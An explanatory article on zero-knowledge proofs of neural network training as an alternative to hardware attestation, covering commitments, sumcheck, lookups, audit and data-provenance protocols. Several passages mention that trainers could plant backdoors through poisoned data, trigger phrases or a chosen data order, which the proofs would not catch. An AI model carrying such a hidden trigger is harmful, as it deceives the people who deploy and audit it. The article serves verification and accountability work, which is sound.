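# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training as an alternative to hardware attestation

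## Checking a claim about a training run without seeing the data or the model

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic method for checking how a neural network was trained. A developer states that a model resulted from a certain dataset and training procedure, and publishes a proof that anyone can check without learning what the data or the model contain. Hardware attestation serves the same purpose using a security feature in the processor, which isolates the running program from the processor's owner and signs a report identifying the program. In cryptographic terms, the developer is the prover and whoever checks the proof is the verifier, who may be an auditor, a customer or a state.

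### A training run as a function

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. The trainer chooses starting weights, usually at random. The trainer also chooses a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and an optimiser, which is a rule for changing the weights to reduce the loss. The computer processes the data in small batches. For each batch, it makes a forward pass, running the model and computing the loss. It then makes a backward pass to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimiser then updates the weights.

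A model that multiplies its input by a single weight illustrates the training cycle. Suppose the weight is 2, the input is 3 and the desired output is 9. The forward pass gives 6, so the squared-error loss is 9 and its gradient with respect to the weight is −18. A learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 2.18, and the loss on the same example drops to about 6.05. A frontier run repeats this cycle up to millions of times, on billions of weights.

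Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one training step as a function, f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁), which takes the weights θ, the optimiser's internal state s and a batch of data d, and returns new weights and a new state. Chaining the steps gives a function for the entire run. In the notation of *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), this is M = T(D, J), where T is the learning algorithm with all its settings, D the dataset, J the randomness and M the finished model. The randomness includes the starting weights and the order of the data, among other things, and a computer can derive all of it from one short number, the seed. The same inputs should then always give the same model, so a claim about a training run becomes a claim that this equation holds, although rounding on real chips can make the results differ.

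### Who wants the check, and why the files stay closed

Several laws attach duties to the amount of computation used in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ (California Legislature analysis). *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that enforcement of these thresholds relies on trainers' own reports.

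A company that pays a service to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the company's own data, sees only the result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the service could skip part of the data or use different settings than it promised, and that this is hard to detect from outside. Readers of research papers face a similar problem. A model's score on a benchmark test means little if the test questions were in its training data, and Liu and Sharma observe that repeating the training, the traditional way for readers to check, costs too much.

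The stakes are higher for states. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an international agreement on AI can depend on whether its members can tell who is complying. Under such an agreement, the prover may itself be a government, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare this with arms control. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty account for nuclear material and visit sites, while the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification regime.

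The obvious way to check such a claim is to give an auditor the data and have them train the model again, but this is hardly feasible for a large model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 processors, and published cost estimates for comparable runs range from $60 million to $120 million. The auditor would also have to see all the data and the model. Garg, Goel and colleagues write in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that companies may refuse to show a model even to auditors, and that an auditor paid by the company it audits is open to pressure.

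Trainers have commercial and legal grounds for refusing to show their data or models. Models can memorise sensitive examples and leak them later, so anyone with the weights may be able to recover some of the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why institutions withhold both. Protecting trade secrets is at least as important a reason. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, and in March a federal judge declined to suspend the law (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). On appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no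 decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

That dispute is over a high-level summary. A regulator who requested the dataset itself would be asking for far more. Even with the summary, readers have to trust the developer that it is accurate.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

The first cryptographic tool for this problem is the hash function, which can commit someone to a file without revealing it. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than strings, but with a good hash function nobody can find two of them.

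A trainer who publishes the hash of a dataset cannot later swap the dataset without detection, so the hash acts as a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) requires a commitment to be binding, so that nobody can later open it to a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the value inside. A bare hash is binding but hides its input poorly. If a medical record can only read "positive" or "negative", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Mixing in a long random number prevents this. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proofs of training for decision-tree models, writes the resulting commitment as c = Com(m; r), where m is the message and r is the randomness. To open the commitment, the trainer reveals m and r, and the verifier recomputes c.

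One hash over a whole dataset has a practical drawback, since checking a single document against it requires all the others. A Merkle tree removes the drawback. Take a dataset of four documents, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

- Hash each document, with its own random number mixed in, to get a, b, c and d.
- Hash these in pairs: p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
- Hash the two results together: root = H(p, q).

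The trainer publishes only the root. If an auditor later asks to see the third document, the trainer hands over C and its random number, plus the two hashes d and p. The auditor computes c from C and the random number, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares it with the published value. If they match, C was the third document in the dataset when the root was published. The auditor learns nothing about A, B or D. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the answer, so for a billion documents the trainer sends about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

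The same construction works for weights, or for anything else that comes in pieces. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the trainer publish one value before the run begins:

H( H(specification) ∥ root(dataset) ∥ root(starting weights) )

Here ∥ means string concatenation, and the specification is a machine-readable description of a complete training step. Publication fixes the inputs to the run but gives no evidence that the trainer ran the stated procedure on them.

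### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim about a training run is true without revealing the data or the model. In the simplest form of such a proof, the prover and verifier both know a function f and a value x, and the prover claims to know a hidden value w, called the witness, such that f(w) = x. Garg and colleagues stress that f can be any computation, including model training. For training, *Holding Secrets Accountable* defines the claim to be that the prover has a dataset D, randomness J and a model M such that M = T(D, J), and that the public value c is a commitment to all three. The verifier gets the training algorithm T, the commitment c and the proof. In practice, the witness also includes every intermediate value of the computation, including every gradient, which makes it much larger than the model.

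Four properties determine how useful such a proof is. The first is completeness, which means that the verifier accepts a true statement if both sides follow the rules, so an honest trainer is not rejected.

Soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Designers commonly aim for a chance of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ or smaller. Balan and colleagues distinguish proofs, which are sound even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, from arguments, which are sound only against one with realistic computing power. Most systems for machine learning are arguments, though the literature calls them proofs.

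Soundness alone would guarantee only that some dataset with the given commitment yields the model. Because the commitment is a short hash of a huge dataset, countless other datasets share it, even if nobody can find one, so this guarantee would establish almost nothing. Proofs of training are therefore designed to have a stricter property, knowledge soundness, under which an accepted proof shows that the prover actually has such a dataset.

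The third property, zero knowledge, means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers define this precisely using a hypothetical program, the simulator, that has no access to the witness but can fix the verifier's random questions in advance. If the simulator can produce records of the exchange that nobody can tell from real ones, then a real record cannot contain usable information about the witness, because the simulator had none to include. The guarantee covers only the witness, so anything the statement makes public, such as the algorithm T in the definition above, stays public.

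A proof is succinct if its size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation it proves. Liang and colleagues say this lets downstream users check a certificate without owning the trainer's processors. A system can be succinct without providing secrecy, and vice versa. Garg and colleagues deliberately gave up some succinctness, reasoning that a model's training needs checking only once. They tested their system on logistic regression, a very simple kind of model, with 250,000 records, and the proof was less than a tenth of the size of the dataset. Checking it took a few minutes, while the training itself took two or three seconds, so the benefit of the proof was privacy rather than saved time.

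Many systems are also non-interactive, meaning that the prover produces one file that a regulator, a customer and a foreign government can all check without asking the prover any questions.

### Arithmetic in a finite field

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, the numbers are 0 to 6, and anything larger wraps round: 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 2, and 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 1. Because 3 × 5 gives 1, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Every number except 0 has such a counterpart, so division never leaves a fraction that needs rounding. Working systems use far larger fields. Xia and colleagues report elements of 31 to 64 bits in some recent designs and about 256 bits in those that rely on elliptic curves.

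To prove a computation, the prover first writes it as equations in the field, called constraints. If θ is the weight, x the input, y the desired output and η the learning rate, the training step of the one-weight model becomes four constraints: u = θx for the model's output, e = u − y for the error, g = 2xe for the gradient and θ′ = θ − ηg for the new weight. The prover first has to scale decimals such as 0.01 to whole numbers.

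Finite fields also allow random checks that take little computation and provide much of the proof's soundness. The prover encodes the values as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a verifier who tests one random point out of p misses a false polynomial with probability at most d/p. This bound is 2/7 when d = 2 and p = 7, which is too high to be useful, but it is negligible when p is near 2²⁵⁶ for any degree that arises in practice.

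### Attestation as the other route

Hardware attestation relies on a signed report from the processor instead of a proof of the arithmetic. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose memory and code the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read or alter. The processor hashes the program loaded there and signs a report of this hash, called the measurement, with a key that the chip vendor vouches for. Intel and AMD build the feature into server processors, and Nvidia builds it into its data-centre chips. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, put the slowdown at under 7% for running a model of 8 billion weights. By contrast, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of even a light form of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. But attestation requires the verifier to trust the vendor. Allen and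 colleagues warn that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a counterfeit environment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this reliance on vendors as a liability for treaties, because only a handful of firms control the chip designs.

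## What a proof of training states, and what it can hide

A proof of training establishes one mathematical statement, called the relation, and nothing beyond it. In its usual form, the verifier holds a training algorithm, Train, and three commitments: c_D to the dataset, c_M to the model and c_r to the randomness used in training. The prover claims to know a dataset D, a model M, training randomness r and blinding numbers a, b and e such that:

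- c_D = Com(D; a)
- c_M = Com(M; b)
- c_r = Com(r; e)
- M = Train(D; r)

Train and r correspond to T and J in the earlier formula for a whole run. The blinding numbers keep the commitments from revealing their contents and do not affect the model.

The line for D prevents the prover from inventing a suitable dataset afterwards, and the line for M links the proof to the model in use. Once c_M is public, a customer can also ask for a proof that a particular answer came from the model behind that commitment. The last line covers the training procedure but not the quality of the data, so a trainer who poisons the dataset before committing to it still satisfies the relation. *ZKBoost* omits r because its method of building decision trees involves no randomness.

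### The first definition and experiment

In 2023 Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the first formal definition. It consists of three algorithms:

- Commit takes D and r and returns a commitment σ.
- Prove takes D and r and returns the model M, a commitment σ′ to it and a proof π.
- Verify takes σ, σ′ and π and accepts or rejects.

For a given D and r, Train has exactly one output. Soundness here means that no efficient cheater, even one who knows D and r, can make Verify accept a commitment to any other model. The definition assumes that the trainer formed σ honestly. *ZKBoost* requires knowledge soundness instead. The 2023 definition also requires the proof to grow more slowly than the training time, but it allows the verifier to work for as long as the training took.

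Earlier proposals proved less. "Proof of learning" aimed only to make forging a training record take as much work as real training, and other researchers later forged such records. The proof system Ligero++ could handle linear regression, but it showed only that the finished model fitted the data well, and it ran out of memory at about 2,000 records. Garg and colleagues object that a good fit is not enough when the training procedure matters, such as when a trainer has promised to use a method that protects the privacy of individual records.

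General-purpose proof systems offered two ways to prove the whole relation, both with large overheads. The first is a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that is succinct and non-interactive. Producing one for a training run takes at least a thousand times as long as the run itself, and most designs must hold every intermediate value in memory. The second, MPC-in-the-head, is much faster for the prover, but its proof is at least as large as the computation.

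MPC stands for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can see. Each party holds a share of every number. Modulo 7, for example, the number 5 can become the shares 6 and 6, because 6 + 6 = 12, which wraps round to 5. One share alone gives no information about the number, yet the parties can add two hidden numbers by each adding their own shares. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover plays all the parties:

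1. The prover splits the data into shares for many imaginary parties and runs the training among them.
2. The prover commits to each party's record of everything it held, sent and received.
3. The verifier picks some parties at random, and the prover opens their records.
4. The verifier checks that these parties followed the rules and that their messages agree.

The opened shares are too few to reconstruct the data. A false result would require many parties to break the rules, so a random selection would almost certainly include at least one of them.

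Garg and colleagues combined MPC-in-the-head with zkSNARK-style proofs. In plain MPC-in-the-head, the prover would send the verifier each opened party's shares of the entire dataset. Their prover withholds those shares and gives short proofs that each opened party added and multiplied them correctly. The verifier still inspects the rounding and comparison steps directly, because these are hard to express efficiently as algebra. The proof's size therefore grows with the number of records in the dataset but not with the number of features in each record.

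They tested this on logistic regression with 262,144 records of 1,024 features each, or 4 GB of data, using a single processor thread.

| Phase | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, before the data exists | Not built | Not built | Under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Checks on the data | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Training | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

Training took about 1 second in ordinary arithmetic and 11.5 seconds in the finite field. The two working phases together took about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training, or 370 times as long as finite-field training. The trainer does not need to repeat the data checks when fitting another model to the same dataset. These figures cover only one pass through the data, and for 300 passes the training phase alone would take the prover nearly two days.

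Security was also somewhat weak. According to the paper, a cheater's chance of surviving the party check is 1 in 2^(n/8) for n parties. With the 512 parties used in the test, that is 1 in 2⁶⁴, much higher than the usual target of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

### Which inputs are public

Later designs differ in which inputs they make public and which they hide. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built ZkAudit for image classifiers and simple recommender systems (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024). Sharma's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), returns to linear and logistic regression. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for frontier models, but nobody has built it yet.

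| Input | Garg and colleagues | Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | *ZKBoost* | Sharma | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Starting weights | Public | Random, or a public model | None | Public | Hidden |
| Final weights | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Public | Hidden |
| Hyperparameters | Public | Public | Public | Public | Mostly hidden |
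| Seed or data order | Hidden, or set by the verifier | Drawn from public randomness or the Merkle root | None | Hidden | Hidden |
| Architecture | Public | Public | Tree depth public, shape hidden | Public | Hidden |
| Loss | Public | Public | Public | Public | Hidden |

All five designs hide the data, though not necessarily its size. In *ZKBoost*, for instance, the numbers of records and features are public parameters.

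Revealing a model's weights can expose its training data, even when the trainer has no commercial reason to hide the weights. In Sharma's scheme, the auditor sees the weights after every step and can therefore work out the gradient. If a linear model trains on one record at a time, the gradient for each feature's weight is the model's error multiplied by that feature, and the gradient for the bias, a constant added to the output, is the error alone. Dividing the first by the second for each feature recovers the record exactly. Larger batches blend many records and make this much harder, but the zero-knowledge property doesn't protect against it, because the weights are public.

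Hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, are normally public, as is the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's layers. Even in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the number of steps and the training schedule are public, and an outsider can infer the number of layers from the length of the published record. XGBoost, the tree-building method that *ZKBoost* covers, cuts off branches that do not improve the model, and earlier proofs for decision trees revealed the resulting shape. *ZKBoost* hides it by filling the gaps with dummy branches, so that every tree looks full, and proves that the dummies are exactly where XGBoost would have cut.

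The loss is public in every scheme built so far, because it is part of Train and a verifier has to know the equations being checked. Any approximations are public too. Garg and colleagues replace the smooth curve of logistic regression with three straight segments, and their proof certifies training with those segments. A trainer whose advantage lies in an unusual loss would reveal it by publishing such a proof.

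### Hiding the loss

A trainer can hide the loss by treating the training procedure as another secret input. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hide the training specification, S, which the trainer commits to before the run. Their published format has no separate entry for the loss, but it requires S to declare every operation in a step, including the loss computation. A public checking program takes S as a hidden input, confirms that it matches the published hash, and checks the training values against the operations that S declares (in the full protocol, only for sampled parts of the run). The verifier needs to know the checking program, which is the same for every model, but never sees S.

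In the relation, M = Train(D; r) becomes M = Run(S, D; r), where Run is the public rule for carrying out any specification S. The prover also adds a commitment to S. Like any other commitment, it needs blinding, because an outsider could otherwise guess an S built from standard components and check the guess against the commitment. A long secret seed inside S would prevent this, but if the seed is public, the trainer would have to add a separate random number.

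The verifier learns almost nothing from the new relation alone, because it establishes only that some procedure, applied to the committed data, gives the committed model. A trainer could take any model, declare its weights to be the starting weights and set the learning rate to zero. Every step would leave the weights unchanged, and the proof would still be valid.

The verifier therefore needs a second proved statement, P(S), where P is a public test that the hidden specification S must pass. P might require that S use the standard loss for predicting the next word, with no added terms. It could instead require that the loss appear on an approved list, which would hide which listed loss the trainer chose. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe such statements about total computation, the type of training (such as the absence of a reinforcement-learning phase) and the content of the data.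 For computation, each step's proof would add the operations implied by S to a running total and show that the total is still below a limit published before the run.

Any test of this kind that is useful to the verifier reveals some of what S was meant to hide. A test of the loss alone is also easy to evade, because a trainer can leave the loss unchanged and add data that teaches the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. P would therefore have to cover the data as well.

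### Fixing the seed

The relation requires only that some r leads from D to M. A trainer who is free to choose r can train with many seeds and publish the most flattering result. They might also do something worse, since Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite an attack in which the order of the training data makes a model change its behaviour on particular inputs without detection. Besides the data order, the trainer could interfere with the random starting weights and sometimes with other parts of r. For example, Garg and colleagues include in r the random values they use for rounding, which turn 1.1 into 2 one time in ten and into 1 otherwise.

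A commitment to the seed prevents the trainer from changing it later, but the trainer can still choose a convenient seed beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' specification has this weakness because it records the seeds without requiring them to come from outside the trainer's control. In Sharma's scheme, the trainer commits to the contents of each batch while proving the step, and the auditor does not check how the trainer selected them.

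The remedy is to fix the data first and then take the seed from a source the trainer does not control. Garg and colleagues let the verifier supply the seed. If it must stay secret, the trainer can commit to one random number before the verifier sends another, and the proof can show that the seed is the hash of both. ZkAudit uses a public source of timestamped random bits, which suits a proof that many people will check. The trainer commits to every training example, sorts the commitments into a fixed order, publishes them, and only then uses those bits to set the training order.

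ZkAudit can also use the Merkle root of the dataset as the seed instead of an outside source, but this is weaker because the trainer can change the blinding number of a single example to get a new root, and therefore a new seed, without changing the data. They can repeat this until they find a seed they like. Using public randomness that appears after the commitment prevents this. Even then, a trainer who dislikes the result can abandon the run and publish a new commitment, so the verifier should ask how many commitments the trainer has published and what happened to each.

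### Later questions about the same data and weights

The basic relation does not cover most of what an auditor wants to know, such as whether the data contained a certain photograph. ZkAudit addresses this in two stages. The trainer first publishes the commitments and a proof of training. Later, a user sends an audit function F, and the trainer computes F(D, M) privately and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct. This second proof recomputes the hash of the weights, so the trainer cannot substitute a different model for the audit.

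Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits from proving times and cloud prices:

- **Suppressed content.** A user suspects that a recommender system is pushing an item down. The audit compares the item's score with those of randomly sampled items. It cost $0.42 to place the item's rank within 5 percentage points and $10.59 to place it within 1.
- **Copyright.** The audit proves that no training image resembles a rights holder's work. For 1,020 photographs of flowers this cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. An audit of the demographic make-up of the data would cost the same.
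- **Changed conditions.** To learn how recommendations would differ with other inputs or settings, the trainer has to train and prove twice, which cost $8,456 on a dataset of film ratings.

The proof guarantees that the trainer computed F correctly, but F may be a poor test. The copyright audit compares numerical features that a program extracts from each image, so its answer depends on the program and on how close a match counts as resemblance. The auditor also needs evidence that the committed data is genuine and that the trainer converted it properly into the model's input format. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest covering these steps with separate proofs for database queries and ordinary programs. Secrecy is also limited, because every answer is public. A function that returned the training data would be a valid F, so a trainer would have to refuse it to keep the data secret.

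### Showing that a third party authorised the data

Some questions depend on a list that neither the trainer nor the auditor holds. Sharma describes a bank that suspects a fintech company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. The bank cannot give its records to an auditor without exposing them again. A proof of training alone does not help, because a thief can commit to stolen data and train on it correctly.

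Sharma's answer uses a zero-knowledge set, a commitment to a collection whose owner can later prove, for any item, whether it belongs, while revealing nothing else about the collection. The protocol has five steps:

1. The bank converts each of its records into a 48-byte key and publishes a commitment to the set of keys.
2. Before training, the trainer publishes the key of every training record, along with a separate commitment to each column of the data table.
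3. The trainer trains the model and proves each step against the column commitments.
4. The bank reads the trainer's keys and proves, for each one, whether it is in the bank's set.
5. The auditor checks the proofs from both sides.

The order of the commitments also protects the trainer, because a bank that committed last could copy the trainer's keys into its own set and then accuse the trainer of theft.

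The auditor can use the result to check for licensing or for theft. If the bank's set contains records it has licensed for training, the auditor can insist that every key be in the set, which proves that the bank authorised all the data. In the theft case, any match counts against the trainer. The thesis calls the bank's set "authorised" but treats a match as a sign of misuse. The licensing check is more robust, because a key depends on the exact contents of the record. A thief can avoid any matches by changing each customer's income by one cent, whereas the same change to a licensed record makes the licensing check fail.

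In tests on a public dataset of credit-card defaults, with at most 256 records and 23 features, the method identified every record from the bank's set and produced no false matches. Each membership proof is about 20 KB and takes about 4.5 milliseconds, however large the bank's set is. At that rate, the proofs for a million training records would total about 20 GB and take about 75 minutes.

Two weaknesses limit the guarantee. The keys contain no random number, since the bank and the trainer must arrive at the same key independently. Anyone who knows most of a customer's record can therefore guess the rest, compute the key and check whether the trainer published it. More seriously, nothing ensures that the trainer's keys and column commitments come from the same data, so a trainer could train on stolen records and publish the keys of harmless ones. Sharma calls this gap the most urgent problem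 to solve and, until it is closed, assumes that the keys and commitments match.

Digital signatures are another way to prove that data was authorised. Garg and colleagues suggest them for a trainer who builds a small model from the outputs of someone else's large one. The owner of the large model signs each output, and the trainer proves that every committed input carries a valid signature. A bank could sign its licensed records in the same way. The signature check and the proof of training could then use the same commitment, which would avoid the mismatch in Sharma's protocol. But signatures can only show that data was authorised, so they would not help a bank prove that someone had used its stolen records.

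## How training steps are proved and joined into one proof

In the relation for a proof of training, the line M = Train(D; r) covers every operation of every training step. A prover could write each multiplication as its own constraint, as in the one-weight model, but a large network performs trillions of multiplications per batch. Specialised systems use the regular structure of this work, which is mostly multiplying large matrices.

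### Checking a matrix product

Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row of the matrix. The first row of A and the first column of B give the top-left entry of the product AB, which is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Suppose the prover claims this value and the verifier wants to check it without working out the sum.

The sumcheck protocol starts by turning the row and the column into polynomials. If k is 0 for the first position and 1 for the second, the formula 1 + k gives the row's entries, 1 and 2, and 5 + 2k gives the column's entries, 5 and 7. Multiplying the formulas gives g(k) = (1 + k)(5 + 2k) = 5 + 7k + 2k², so the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 19. The check then has four steps:

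1. The prover sends the coefficients of g, which are 5, 7 and 2.
2. The verifier computes g(0) = 5 and g(1) = 14 and confirms that they add up to 19.
3. The verifier picks a random field element as a challenge, say k = 3, and computes g(3) = 44 from the coefficients.
4. The verifier obtains the values of the row and column formulas at k = 3, which are 4 and 11, and confirms that 4 × 11 = 44.

Suppose the prover claims that the entry is 20. The true g would fail at step 2, so the prover must send a different polynomial, such as h(k) = 5 + 9k + k², which passes step 2 because h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 15 = 20. But h agrees with g only at k = 0 and k = 2. At k = 3 it gives 41, and the verifier rejects the claim. The prover must send h before learning the challenge, so the d/p bound for random checks applies with d = 2, and the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/p, whichever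 polynomial the prover chooses. In a 31-bit field this is about one in a billion, which is too high, so systems with small fields draw their challenges from a larger field built on top of the small one.

The protocol saves the verifier no work on a sum of two terms, but it saves a lot on long sums. Each position in a row of 4,096 entries can be written with 12 binary digits, and the row's polynomial has one variable for each digit. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a paper on proving the outputs of transformers, sets out the general procedure. In each round, the prover replaces the earlier variables with the verifier's challenges, sums over the later ones, and sends the resulting polynomial in the one remaining variable. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the result of the previous round, then sends a new challenge. After 12 rounds, the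 verifier has received 36 coefficients and needs only one value of the row's polynomial and one of the column's. A false claim passes with probability at most 24/p. The number of terms the prover has to process halves each round, so all the rounds together take about twice as long as the first.

One sumcheck can also cover every entry of the product. The polynomial A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k gives all four entries of A when i and k are 0 or 1. Likewise, B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j gives the entries of B, and C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij gives those of the product, C. Such polynomials, in which no variable is squared, are called multilinear extensions. The verifier picks random values for i and j, say 2 and 5, and the prover shows by sumcheck that

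C(2, 5) = A(2, 0) × B(0, 5) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 5) = 5 × 10 + 6 × 12 = 122.

A single wrong entry in C would change its polynomial's value at almost every point, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal the error. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications. According to Xia and colleagues, the prover's work in the sumcheck grows only in proportion to the number of entries in the matrices, here about 17 million each.

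### From one product to a training step

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs, called activations, by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a non-linear function. If we ignore the non-linear functions for now, a sumcheck reduces a claim about a layer's output to two smaller claims, one about the layer's weights and one about its input activations. Those activations are the previous layer's output, so the next sumcheck can start from the second claim. This repeats back to the first layer, where the remaining claim is about the data. The method is called the GKR protocol, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

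The probability of error adds up along the chain but stays tiny. For one forward pass through models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues put the combined probability of error from all sumchecks and lookups below 1 in 2²⁰⁹. The commitments are the weaker part of their system, at roughly 1 in 2¹²⁷.

A training step also includes the backward pass and the weight update. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, write out the equations for a fully connected network, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Let A₀ be the data, Y the desired outputs and L the number of layers. Layer ℓ has weights W_ℓ, and its output is Z_ℓ before the non-linear function and A_ℓ after it. G(X) stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and η for the learning rate. With a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, one step is:

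- forward pass: Z_ℓ = A_(ℓ−1) W_ℓ
- error at the output: G(Z_L) = Z_L − Y
- gradient passed back to the layer below: G(A_ℓ) = G(Z_(ℓ+1)) W_(ℓ+1)ᵀ
- gradient for the weights: G(W_ℓ) = A_(ℓ−1)ᵀ G(Z_ℓ)
- update: new W_ℓ = W_ℓ − η G(W_ℓ)

Apart from a constant factor, these are matrix versions of the constraints for the one-weight model. The backward pass adds two more matrix products per layer (only one for the first layer, since the data needs no gradient), and the update adds a subtraction. The mark ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, which adds no work to a sumcheck because it only swaps the polynomial's two variables.

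Most of these matrices appear in more than one equation. A layer's weights, for instance, appear in the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Each use produces a claim about the weights at a different random point, and the prover has to show that all the claims concern the same matrix. Otherwise a trainer could use one set of weights to compute the loss and another to compute the gradient. Sun and colleagues multiply these claims by random coefficients, add them up and prove the total with one more sumcheck.

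Developers usually train large language models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. A proof must therefore cover these averages as well as the weights, and square roots and division are not simple field arithmetic.

### Lookups for non-linear functions

The most common simple non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A polynomial that matches ReLU over 16-bit integers must be zero at all 32,768 negative inputs but not zero everywhere. Its degree must therefore be at least 32,768, which is far too high for an efficient sumcheck.

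A lookup argument avoids the polynomial by using a public table of all valid input-output pairs. For ReLU on inputs from −2 to 2, the table is (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2). Suppose the network applied ReLU three times, to 2, −1 and 2 again. The prover commits to the three pairs used, (2, 2), (−1, 0) and (2, 2), and to the number of times each table row occurs among them. The verifier then sends a random number α, and each pair (x, y) becomes the single number x + αy. If α is 10, the three uses become 22, −1 and 22. Finally, the verifier sends a second random number β, and the prover shows that

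1/(β − 22) + 1/(β + 1) + 1/(β − 22) = 2/(β − 22) + 1/(β + 1).

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table row, multiplied by its count. If the prover had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the left side would contain 1/(β − 9). No row of the table produces this term, so the two sides would differ for almost every β. Both sides are sums, so the prover can use sumcheck again to prove that they are equal. This form of lookup is called LogUp.

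A lookup argument takes more work as the number of lookups and the size of the table grow. A table for every 32-bit input would have 4.3 billion rows, so provers split large numbers into parts. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total. Because eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ × eᵇ, two tables of 65,536 rows each can replace the large one. To prove the division, the prover shows that multiplying the result by the total gives eˢ, up to rounding. Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, needs an inverse square root, which can come from a table, and the rest is ordinary arithmetic.

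The backward pass often needs no further tables. For example, if softmax outputs the probabilities q and the gradient with respect to them is v, the gradient with respect to softmax's inputs is q × (v − t) for each entry, where t is the sum of all the products q × v. The prover has already shown that the values of q are correct, so only multiplication, addition and rounding remain to be proved.

In ordinary training, matrix products take most of the time, but in a proof the non-linear functions can take longer. Liang and colleagues measured the time needed to prove a forward pass over 512 tokens (short pieces of text) in language models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds. Softmax, a non-linear function, accounted for 56 to 64% of that time, while the products with weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds. Softmax takes so long because the attention mechanism,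 which relates each token to the others, produces many 512 × 512 grids of scores. With 32 grids per layer, the most in these tests, softmax has to process about 8.4 million scores in each layer.

### Commitments that open at any point

At the end of each sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of a hidden matrix's polynomial at a random point. In the first example, these values were 4 for the row and 11 for the column. A polynomial commitment lets the prover prove the polynomial's value at any point without revealing the matrix's entries. A Merkle root over the row would be unsuitable because the prover would use it by revealing the entries, 1 and 2, which the verifier should not see.

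Such a value is always a weighted sum of the entries. At k = 3, the row's polynomial equals −2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 4, and anyone can compute the multipliers −2 and 3 from the challenge. The prover therefore only has to show that a weighted sum of committed numbers equals 4.

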